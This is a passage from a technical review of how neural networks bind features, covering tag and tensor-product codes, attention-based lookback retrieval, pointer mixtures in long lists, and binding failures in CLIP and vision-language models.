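Why would a network go to this trouble when it could add tags? Because adding works only while the items stay apart. Take the tagged activations from Feng and Steinhardt's account and sum them into one vector. The red square and blue circle give

*f*<sub>E</sub>(square) + *b*<sub>E</sub>(0) + *f*<sub>A</sub>(red) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(0) + *f*<sub>E</sub>(circle) + *b*<sub>E</sub>(1) + *f*<sub>A</sub>(blue) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(1).

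In the swapped scene, blue gets the tag *b*<sub>A</sub>(0) and red gets *b*<sub>A</sub>(1). The sum has the same four features and four tags in a different order, so the total is identical and doesn't record which tag went with which feature. Tags work in a transformer only because each token keeps its own vector.

A single pooled vector therefore needs a product or some other nonlinear code, and the nonlinear step has to come before the sum. For example, squaring each entry of a tagged vector works because (*f* + *b*)² = *f*² + 2*fb* + *b*², where the middle term is a product of content and tag that differs between the two scenes.

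Transformers also have a more natural way to bind properties by multiplication. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that represents an ordered pair (*x*, *y*) as *Ax* + *By*, where *A* and *B* are different fixed matrices. The square's colour would be multiplied by *A* and the circle's by *B*, so swapping the colours changes the sum. Each term in the sum is a product of role and filler, because the matrix that multiplies the filler depends on its role. Wattenberg and Viégas note that an attention layer does something similar, since each attention head multiplies what it copies by its own matrices. A network could end up with a product code this way without multiplying a colour vector by a shape vector.

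The problem arises in language models wherever one token has to summarise several others, such as the full stop after a sentence. It also arises in models that turn a whole text into one vector for search, and in image encoders, where researchers look for quadratic structure in the summary vector.

### Four interpretability methods from one formula

If networks do store role-filler products, several established findings about their activations should follow from that fact. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derived four of them from the formula

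*h* = *W*(Σ *f*<sub>i</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>i</sub>) + *b*.

Here *h* is an activation, and *W* is a matrix that turns the flattened sum of products into a vector of the same length as *h*. The experimenter lists the role-filler pairs in each input, and training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula approximates the activations of a frozen network.

Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into one vector. These networks copied or reversed lists of six numbers, and they still produced the right list 99.97% of the time when the formula's output replaced their own vectors. Zhang and McCoy also fitted the formula to six larger models, which read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. Three were embedding models, which turn a text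 into one vector (ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B), and three were language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). The formula explained at least 90% of the variance in the embedding models' vectors, but only 64% to 74% of the variance in the language models' activations at the full stop.

**Additive analogies.** In many networks, adding and subtracting the vectors for some inputs can give approximately the vector for another. For the number lists, ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ is close to ⟨2 5 7⟩. The last two lists differ only in their second number, so by the formula, subtracting ⟨3 1 0⟩ from ⟨3 5 0⟩ leaves *W*((*f*<sub>5</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>) ⊗ *r*<sub>2nd</sub>), and adding this to ⟨2 1 7⟩ gives ⟨2 5 7⟩. When Zhang and McCoy computed this difference from the formula instead of running the network on two more lists, the analogies worked as well or better.

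**Linear probes.** We can use the formula to build a probe for the subject of a sentence without training. The probe approximately undoes *W*, multiplies by the unbinding vector for "subject", and compares the result with each filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one linear probe.

A sparse autoencoder expresses an activation as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large learned collection. Zhang and McCoy instead constructed one feature for each pair, such as actor-as-subject. Ordinary autoencoders learn their features without this list of pairs, so the fair comparison is with the autoencoders that Zhang and McCoy trained to use it.

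| Measure | Model | Standard | Constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| probe accuracy, subject | ModernBERT | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| probe accuracy, subject | Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| autoencoder reconstruction (*R*²) | ModernBERT | 0.968 | 0.929 |
| autoencoder reconstruction (*R*²) | Qwen3-8B | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| autoencoder feature quality | Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| autoencoder feature quality | GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.9% |

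Feature quality is the chance that a feature is more active on a sentence that contains its pair than on one that doesn't. The constructed versions usually score slightly lower, and the probe for ModernBERT loses nearly ten points.

In the activation patching experiment, the language models read "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and had to continue with "actor". Standard patching copies an activation from a run in which the subject is a linguist. The constructed patch adds the predicted difference between the two activations, *W*((*f*<sub>linguist</sub> − *f*<sub>actor</sub>) ⊗ *r*<sub>subject</sub>), to the original activation. Across layers and token positions, the effects of the two kinds of patch correlated at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models.

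### How much a good fit proves

These results are weaker evidence for multiplication than they seem. The sentences use 82 different words and three roles, and the filler vectors have 128 or 256 dimensions while the role vectors have four. With so few words and so many dimensions, *W* can assign each word-role pair its own arbitrary vector. The formula then requires only that an activation be a sum of vectors, one per pair, and all four derivations need only that assumption. A network that stored actor-as-subject and actor-as-object as two unrelated features would pass the same tests equally well.

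The product adds reuse, since both pairs contain the same vector for "actor". Leaving some pairs out when fitting the formula tests this, because if the network's pairs are unrelated, the missing ones can't be predicted from the others. Zhang and McCoy left one number out of each list position and then tested on lists that contained at least one of the missing pairs. Substituting the formula's output still gave the right list 94% of the time on average, and 82% in the worst case. For the embedding models, they kept seven nouns out of subject position and seven others out of object position. *R*² fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

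McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran the same kind of test on a wider range of networks and tasks, and most passed. The exceptions were a transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS-20B doing arithmetic. They also checked the method on artificial networks whose codes they knew, and it generalised to new pairs only when the code reused its parts.

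Their other controls show that the format does not fit everything. For recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters, roles based on a letter's position from both ends gave a near-perfect approximation, while roles based only on its position from the left gave a poor one. Roles defined by a letter's neighbours also gave a worse approximation than the both-ends roles, even though there are 729 of them and only 21 both-ends roles. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to an unbound list, failed on every task that depends on order but worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

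The most ambitious test replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations for the variable part of the input, at every layer, with the formula's output. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. McCoy and colleagues also edited single pairs. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" in its role as the object's adjective and added it back as the subject's adjective. The model then continued the text as if the economists were the polite ones. Edits of this type worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate across all 31 types of edit was 90%.

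Editing only a word's own token worked nearly as well as editing more tokens for replacing the word, but much less well for moving it to another role. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over other tokens too. This fits poorly with the idea that a tag on the item itself determines what it is bound to, although these are grammatical tasks rather than lists of people and countries.

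McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS-20B's middle-layer activation at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly, and 96% when given the formula's approximations of the activations instead. They interpret this as showing that the model implements the format imperfectly and the formula corrects the errors. But the formula uses the true list of words and positions, so the higher score could also come from information that the activation has lost.

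Even a perfect fit would not show which code a network uses. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major schemes of this kind, including holographic ones, are special cases of the formula, and they do not claim that networks compute outer products. The formula can also reproduce an additive tag. If the filler *f* and the tag *t* each have a 1 appended, their outer product contains *f* and *t* as separate entries, which *W* can combine into *f* + *t*. A good fit therefore does not distinguish multiplication from addition when a token holds a single item. Only vectors that hold several items can distinguish them, because additive tags fail there. GPT-OSS-20B's tokens apparently do hold several items, since roles that let each token encode only itself fitted worse than the best scheme that also included earlier words.

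A quadratic probe might distinguish a product code from an additive tag. For a single pair of filler *f* and role *r*, the matrix is *E* = *fr*<sup>T</sup>, and any linear score computed from it depends on the filler as well as the role. Reading the role regardless of the filler requires multiplying entries of *E* together, as in *E*<sup>T</sup>*E* = |*f*|² *rr*<sup>T</sup>, which depends on the filler only through its length. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) included a quadratic probe for this reason. In three language models, however, linear probes could tell from the residual stream whether an entity was acting or being acted on, with near-perfect accuracy for pairs of entities left out of training. An additive tag predicts this result, but a product code could also produce it if all the entities' vectors share a component, as those of words for people plausibly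 do.

### Duplicate features

Wattenberg and Viégas warned in 2024 that if networks combine vectors in these ways, methods that look for one direction per concept can mislead. They relied mostly on idealised examples. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, so that the activation becomes *t*<sub>i</sub> + *At*<sub>i−1</sub>. If *v* is the direction for toxic content, toxicity appears along *v* when the current token is toxic and along *Av* when the previous one was. A sparse autoencoder would list these as two features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates "echo features" and the general problem "feature multiplicity".

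Someone trying to make the model less toxic could easily subtract the wrong vector. A probe trained on the last token of a prompt, typically a harmless function word, might find only *Av*. Subtracting *Av* would then do little if the next word depends mainly on *v*. The best direction for predicting what a network will do can therefore differ from the best direction for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies that report this difference.

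Outer products make the duplication much worse, because *m* features can combine into *m*² pairs. Some of these pairs would be too rare for any method to find without enormous amounts of data. For example, the concepts in "inspiring architecture" might each be common enough to get a feature, even if the combination is not. In one language model, an autoencoder found no general feature for English prepositions, but it did find one for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry.

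Zhang and McCoy's constructed autoencoders show the effect on a small scale. They need 159 features for 82 words, because every noun has one feature as a subject and another as an object. We know from the formula which of these features belong together, but we don't know this in advance for an ordinary autoencoder. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest searching for a single linear transformation that maps many features onto their duplicates.

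## The view that binding is done by attention when a question is asked

Tags and products are ways for a network to store a binding, while the third view is mainly about how the network retrieves one. As a language model reads "Ann loves pie", information about both Ann and pie collects at one token, usually the last of the group. It stays there until a question about Ann or pie is asked, when attention retrieves the information needed to answer it.

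This would be a sensible way to handle text, because a model has to process a story without any information about which questions will follow. Labelling information as it comes in and looking it up later takes much less computation than working out every possible answer in advance, since the number of possible questions grows quickly with the length of the story.

### Addresses, pointers and payloads

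In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out such a mechanism in detail for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model stories with two characters, two containers and two drinks. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is then asked what one character believes one container holds. The right answer is "unknown" if the character neither filled that container nor saw it being filled. When neither character could see the other, the model answered 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 35% for the 8B version of Llama 3.

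Each act of retrieval is called a lookback. The model first copies a piece of information from an early token to two places. One copy, the address, goes to a token that also holds the payload, which is the information to be retrieved. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where the payload will be used. Attention turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. The two match because they come from the same original, so attention copies the payload to the later token.

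To report what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model needs two lookbacks:

1. The model numbers everything by order of mention, so Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink. (These numbers are ordering IDs.)
2. It copies Bob's number and the bottle's number to the token "beer", where they form an address. The payload beside them is beer's own number.
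3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and the model copies their numbers to the final token, just before the answer. This is the pointer.
4. In the *binding lookback*, the pointer matches the address at "beer" and attention fetches the payload, "first drink".
5. In the *answer lookback*, "first drink" becomes a pointer itself. It matches the number at "beer", and attention fetches the word.

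If the question is instead about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines the first character with the second container. No drink has that address, which is consistent with the answer "unknown".

Steps 4 and 5 could be a single step, since attention could fetch the word "beer" as soon as it finds the right token. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the model fetches a number first. In the original run, the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". A second story introduces Carla and her cup first and uses new drinks, so the answer to the same question is "tea". They copied the activation at the final token from the second run into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation contained the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is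 wrong in both stories. The copied activation must have contained something like "the first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the original.

The copied activation could also have contained a token position, because the two stories share a template. But the result was the same with unrelated stories from BigToM, a benchmark on reasoning about beliefs, where a fixed position would rarely pick out the right word. In one example, the correct answer was "almond milk". The copied activation came from an unrelated story in which the first of the two possible answers was correct, and the model then answered "oat milk", the first possible answer in its own story. Prakash and colleagues call their BigToM results preliminary because they could not run all of their experiments on the benchmark.

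To find the addresses, they swapped the story's two sentences and copied the activation at each drink from that version into the original run. The word "beer" stayed the same but now carried the numbers of the second character, container and drink. A question about Carla's cup should then lead to "beer", and it did so most reliably when they copied at layers 33 to 38.

The experimenters also exchanged the activations at the characters and containers. If the model copies the numbers from there to both the address and the pointer, the exchange alone should not change the answer, because both copies change and still match. The answer should change only if the experimenters also hold the drinks' activations fixed, which keeps the old addresses in place. Both predictions were correct. This is the best evidence for the mechanism, since few other explanations would predict both results.

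All of these tests used questions that the model already answered correctly. Nobody in the stories refills a container, so the tests do not show what happens to a binding when a property changes.

### What one character saw another do

Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's. Bob should now know that the cup contains coffee, although he did not fill it. Prakash and colleagues propose another lookback for this case, in which the model forms a "visibility ID" at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the ID stays there as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. When the two match, attention copies a payload to the question that lets the model use Carla's knowledge to answer a question about Bob.

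To test this, Prakash and colleagues took stories in which one character could not see the other's actions and copied in activations from stories in which he could. The copying worked if the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying activations from the visibility sentence worked at layers 10 to 23, and copying those from the question and answer prompt worked after layer 31. At layers 24 to 31, neither worked alone, but copying both together did. They take this as a sign of a lookback, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched.

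However, a simpler possible explanation is that several layers each carry part of the information directly from the visibility sentence to the question. Halfway through the layers, neither the sentence nor the question would then hold all the information the remaining layers need, so only copying both would replace all of it. The content of the payload is also uncertain. Experiments that blocked attention to earlier sentences suggest that it is the observed character's order number, but they used only two characters and so could not settle this. The evidence for the visibility lookback is therefore weaker than the evidence for the other two.

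### Retrieval by position, by name and by direct pointer

Retrieval by order looks better than it is when a list has only two pairs, because each pair is either first or last, and those are the easy cases. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three kinds of pointer. Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and is asked what Tim loves.

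- **Positional** retrieval uses the pointer "group 4" and fetches whatever the fourth group contains.
- **Lexical** retrieval uses the pointer "Tim" and fetches the item that shares a group with Tim.
- **Reflexive** retrieval uses a pointer to "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already found.

All three give "tea", so the model's ordinary answers cannot tell us which it uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore paired each text with a second one that makes the pointers disagree:

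| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| group 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the second text and copied the activation at its final token into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The activation should contain the pointers "group 2", "Ann" and a direct pointer to "pie". In the original text, group 2 contains jam, Ann goes with ale, and the direct pointer still leads to "pie". The model should therefore answer "jam" if it relies on position, "ale" if it relies on the name and "pie" if it relies on the direct pointer. If the copied activation has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

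The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied activation might contain either the answer itself or a pointer to it. To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the pie in the second text with cod, which does not occur in the original. If the activation contained the answer itself, the model would answer "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model did not answer "cod" at the chosen layer, but it did one layer later, so it can name things that are missing from the text.

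### Why left-to-right attention needs a direct pointer

Lexical retrieval fails when the question asks who loves tea, which explains why a model would use a direct pointer instead of simply fetching the word once it has found "tea". Lexical retrieval would require the token "Tim" to have an address that contains "tea". But "Tim" comes before "tea", and a token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea.

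The model can, however, copy a pointer to "Tim" into the activation at "tea". When the question mentions tea, attention copies this pointer from the earlier "tea" to the final token, where the model uses it to find "Tim". Positional retrieval would also work here, because the model can number Tim as soon as it reads his name. The direct pointer is necessary only because positional retrieval is unreliable in long lists.

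Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention between particular tokens. When the question asked for the first item of a group, they blocked attention from the question's key word to its earlier occurrence and to the token after that, which cut accuracy to 6% when done in layers 8 to 12. When the question asked for the second item, they blocked attention from the key word to every listed item at every layer, and the model was still right 90% of the time. We'd expect this from a lexical pointer, which needs only the name in the question.

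### The middle of a long list

The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten. The tasks ranged from objects in boxes to dictionaries in Python code. With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. Names (the lexical pointer) and direct (reflexive) pointers had more influence there. The lexical pointer dominated when the model had to find the last item of a group, and the reflexive pointer when it had to find the first.

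The 20% figure measures only how often the model chose the item that position indicated when experimenters made the three pointers disagree, which doesn't happen in ordinary text. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the one that position indicated, so position still influenced them, though imprecisely. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other two pointers, the model consistently chose the item that both indicated.

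They summarised the mixture in a formula. If the pointers indicate groups *i*<sub>P</sub>, *i*<sub>L</sub> and *i*<sub>R</sub>, the score of the item in group *i* is

*w*<sub>P</sub> · *N*(*i*; *i*<sub>P</sub>, σ) + *w*<sub>L</sub> [if *i* = *i*<sub>L</sub>] + *w*<sub>R</sub> [if *i* = *i*<sub>R</sub>].

*N* is a bell curve centred on the group that position indicates, and its width σ depends on that group's place in the list. The name and the direct pointer each add a bonus to a single group, whose size also depends on the group's place in the list. Converting the scores into probabilities predicts the model's answer.

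Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to gemma-2-2b-it on texts about musicians, using 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of the three pointers. They then compared its predictions with the model's probabilities on combinations that they had left out of the fitting:

| Version of the formula | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| all three pointers | 0.95 |
| all three, but position indicates exactly one group | 0.85 |
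| name and direct pointer only | 0.67 |
| every group equally likely | 0.50 |
| position only, indicating exactly one group | 0.44 |

The paper describes the first row as 95% agreement, but that figure is a Jensen-Shannon similarity, not the share of answers the formula predicts. The measure runs from 0 for distributions that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones, and an uninformative formula already scores 0.50. The paper also averages the model's probabilities over 150 texts for each combination, which removes much of the variation between texts. The comparisons between rows are more informative. Blurring the positional pointer adds 0.10 to the score, and removing it entirely lowers the score to 0.67, so position still matters a great deal.

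Longer lists also make longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list to test whether length alone blurred the positions. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. But with 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, names had less influence, and position gave the model almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the very first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

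### Order and names inside an attention head

Gur-Arieh and colleagues inferred the pointers from the model's answers. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the queries and keys of single attention heads, where the model compares pointers with addresses. A head is one of several units in an attention layer, each with its own queries and keys. It scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of query and key, *q* · *k*. This score is a single number, so we can't tell from it whether the tokens matched in order, in name or in something else.

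The outer product *qk*<sup>T</sup> keeps separate the products that the dot product sums. Lee and colleagues used texts that put nine objects in nine boxes and then ask which box holds one of them. They averaged the outer product over boxes whose place in the list matched that object's, and subtracted the average over the other boxes. This leaves the part of the interaction due to matching order. Its main directions define an order subspace in the queries and another in the keys. They found the lexical subspaces with a similar comparison, using copies of each text in which a different object replaced the one asked about.

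In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the order subspace usually had two or three dimensions, and the lexical subspace usually had nine or ten. Lee and colleagues then swapped only the parts of the correct box's key and another box's key that lie in one subspace. Swapping the parts in either subspace moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. They ran the same kind of test on Qwen3-4B.

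Because dot products add up, they could also divide each score into its sources:

*q* · *k* = *q*<sub>order</sub> · *k* + *q*<sub>name</sub> · *k* + *q*<sub>rest</sub> · *k*.

In one example, the head gave part of its score to one wrong box because of order and part to another because of the name. These errors would be hard to notice in the final attention pattern. Another part of the score was unexplained. Direct pointers might account for some of this, but Lee and colleagues did not look for them, and their method finds only the features that a researcher thinks to compare. Their results show that order and names are separate parts of the match between query and key. They measured where the heads attended but not what the model answered, so the results don't show how much each part contributes to the answer.

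### How a network learns to look up variables

Programs are a cleaner test of retrieval than stories, because a variable's name carries no meaning. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on programs like this one:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The question in the last line is the value of z, and the answer is 8. The actual programs had 16 assignments before the question. The answer was up to four steps away, and other chains of variables were included as distractions.

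Over the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mostly because it gave the number on the first or second line, which was a good guess because long chains tended to start there. Accuracy later rose again, to over 99.9% on new programs by the end of training. Five more training runs went through the same three phases.

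To see how the finished network finds the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and copied activations from the changed program one place at a time. In the example, the number moves from the 8 on the first line to the b on the second, then to the q on the third, and finally to the colon after the question. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 do most of this copying, and heads in layer 11 deliver the answer. The token on the right-hand side of each line therefore works like a memory cell, with the variable's name as its address and the number as its content. Wu and colleagues found separate subspaces for the name and the number. Exchanging only the name subspace between two programs had the predicted effect 87% of the time, compared with 92% for the number subspace.

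The finished network still used the early guess. When the answer was on the first line, the network usually sent it straight to the final token in the earliest layers. This shortcut worked only for programs of about the same length as those in training. Accuracy on first-line answers fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The network handled other lengths well when the answer was further down.

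Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered the value of an assigned variable at most 31% of the time, and the complete state of the program only 9% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. But the question comes last, so the network processes each line without information about which bindings it will need. Any processing it does on the right-hand side of a line must therefore also occur for chains that turn out to be irrelevant. A better explanation for the poor probe results is that each value is stored at its own line, not in a summary at the end of every line.

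Further training can also improve retrieval without changing how it works. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) compared a language model with fine-tuned versions of it, including one trained on mathematics that was much better at tracking entities. Mostly the same circuit, or set of components inside the network, tracked entities in all of them by following the position of the right entity. The original model's circuit performed better when run inside the fine-tuned models than the complete original model did. Fine-tuning seems to have made the components better at handling information about position. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that a step along the order direction had about twice the usual effect in a fine-tuned model. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that position explained only part of the behaviour in the 2024 experiments, which used lists of seven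 groups.

### Whether retrieval replaces tags

The experiments rule out the view that nothing joins an object to its property until a question arrives. If that were true, the activations in the story would contain no bindings. But exchanging only the activations at the drinks changed the answers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The activation at "beer" cannot depend on a question that comes later, so it must already have contained the information about who filled what with beer.

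Lookbacks mostly explain how a model uses its tags. Feng and Steinhardt showed that a name and a country carry linked tags, but not how a question about the name leads to the country. The binding lookback explains that step, with order numbers as the tags. Under the lookback account, we should also expect the last item of a group to carry copies of the other items' tags along with its own, whereas in the tag account each item carries only its own.

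Lexical retrieval is harder to describe as tagging, because a tag carries no content, while a lexical address identifies a particular name, such as Ann. This is closer to the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found in multiple-choice questions, where the activations for each option apparently contained its letter. Lee and colleagues call all three mechanisms tags, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. But a tag should still work when the content around it changes, and a lexical address should not. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied in pointers to names or items that did not occur in the text, the model relied on position instead, and its answers were spread around the correct group. Feng and Steinhardt could replace a name and still get the right city for the new one, but their texts had only two or three people. In the middle of a list of 20, the same replacement should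 fail much more often.

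## The view that image encoders record features without binding them

On the fourth account, a network only lists the features in its input and never binds them. Language models clearly do more than this, but the account is more plausible for image encoders, because many of them compress a whole picture into one vector, where tags alone cannot keep objects apart. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. After training, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how well a caption fits an image.

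Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP should score the caption "an orange square and a blue triangle" higher than "a blue square and an orange triangle", but the two scores are nearly equal and the wrong caption often scores higher. This failure is usually called bag-of-words behavior, after *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). A bag of words is a text reduced to the words it contains, without their order. Between 2022 and 2024, other researchers built a series of benchmarks from similar swaps. In one of them, SugarCrepe, the wrong captions are all fluent and make sense, so a model can't reject them as bad English.

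Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated the basic test on three sets of artificial images with two objects each. CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time on CLEVR, which shows simple coloured shapes, and 51% on PUG:SPAR, which shows animals. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's attribute depends on which side of the picture it is on, so they also made a version without this shortcut, PUG:SPARE. CLIP scored 50% on it, the same as guessing.

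We would expect these results if image and caption embeddings were both sums of feature vectors, since the two captions would then have the same embedding. But the test only measures how well an image embedding matches a caption embedding, so the pairing of colours and shapes could be missing from either one, or present in both in forms that don't match.

### Errors in crowded scenes

Models that describe images in words make binding errors too. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all now several generations old. One task resembled Treisman and Gelade's search experiment. The models detected a green circle among red circles perfectly, whether there were 4 distractors or 50. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with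 five objects and did much worse with more.

In their most direct test, they asked the models to list every object in a scene. They also counted each scene's *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because the X and one triangle share a colour while the two triangles share a shape. A model that loses track of the pairings might report a yellow X. Errors rose with the number of triplets, as predicted, and also with the number of objects. Models that generate images from text also made more errors as the number of triplets rose.

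However, Campbell and colleagues measured errors by the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one, so an omitted object counts as an error, just as a miscoloured one does. They also varied the number of triplets by changing how many colours and shapes a scene contained. Scenes with more triplets therefore tend to contain objects that are more alike, and a model that skips or merges similar objects would show much the same pattern of errors.

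The counting results raise a similar problem. The models counted up to about five objects well and became much worse from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects that share features. But swapping features between identical objects changes nothing, so the model cannot be miscounting them because it attaches colours to the wrong shapes. More likely, it loses track of which object is where, which is a binding failure only if location counts as a feature.

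GPT-4v reported objects' features more accurately when the objects were shown in separate images. Asked for the features of every object in a puzzle made of three pairs, it was right 85% of the time when all the pairs were in one image, and always right when each pair had its own. But binding errors don't explain every failure on these puzzles. Gemini Ultra 1.5 got all the features right in both conditions but solved only 56% of the puzzles with one image and 60% with three.

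Campbell and colleagues also argue that binding errors suggest the models build their representations of objects from shared features. A network with a separate code for every combination, such as red-square and green-circle, would have no individual features to recombine. The errors therefore support the claim that the models use feature codes, but not that they use only feature codes. The researchers also had to infer this from behaviour, because they could not look inside these proprietary models.

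### What each encoder contains on its own

To find out where CLIP's failure comes from, Koishigarina and colleagues trained two linear probes for each shape or animal, one to predict its attribute from the image embedding alone and the other from the caption embedding alone. The table compares the probes' accuracy on test data with CLIP's accuracy at choosing between captions.

| Dataset | CLIP choosing between captions | Attribute from image embedding | Attribute from caption embedding |
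|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% |

Both embeddings therefore encode which attribute goes with which object, at least when there are two objects. With more objects, the accuracy of the probes on captions stayed above 80%.

The paper compares these figures with a random guess among all the attributes, which would be right 12% or 25% of the time. That baseline is too low, because an unbound list would narrow the cube's colour down to the two colours in the scene, and a probe using it could be right about half the time. The researchers also trained encoders to report only which attributes are present. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for captions, so the encoders retain some information about which attribute belongs to which object.

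Untrained networks also retain some information about which object has which property. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) used a stricter test, in which a probe had to rank every object in the scene above every absent combination. The probe succeeded on 96% of images and all captions with CLIP's embeddings. With untrained, randomly weighted encoders, it succeeded on 71% of images and 60% of captions, so only the difference can be due to what CLIP learned.

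It may seem odd that two embeddings can both contain the pairing and still fail to match on it. A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first entry of each embedding stand for the features that both scenes share, and let images encode the pairing in the second entry but captions in the third:

| Scene | Image embedding | Caption embedding |
|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
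| red circle, blue square | (2, −1, 0) | (2, 0, −1) |

A probe on either column can distinguish the two scenes perfectly. But the first image has a dot product of 4 with both captions, and the two cosines are also equal because all four vectors have the same length. A linear map that moves the third entry of each caption into the second changes the right caption to (2, 1, 0), which scores 5, and the wrong one to (2, −1, 0), which scores 3.

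Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear map of this kind on CLIP's caption embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. It improved CLIP's performance on ARO (the benchmark from the 2022 bag-of-words paper), on SugarCrepe and on ordinary photographs. A linear map cannot add information about the caption, so the embeddings must already have contained information about which attribute belongs to which object. The researchers suggest that CLIP's training does too little to make it use this information. That seems plausible, because a training batch will rarely contain both an image's caption and the same caption with the colours swapped.

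### From features to the embedding of a scene

Uselis and colleagues then asked what form the pairing takes. They averaged the embeddings of all scenes that contain a given object, such as a red cube, to get a vector *u* for that object. The embedding of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of their vectors:

*f*(scene) ≈ *u*(object 1) + *u*(object 2).

These sums account for 92% of the variance in CLIP's caption embeddings. For its image embeddings, the figure is 84% on PUG:SPARE and 83% on CLEVR. The sums can also be edited like the activations in the tag experiments. Subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a green cube should turn the embedding of a scene with a red cube into that of a scene with a green cube. On CLEVR, the real embedding closest to the result was almost always that of the intended scene.

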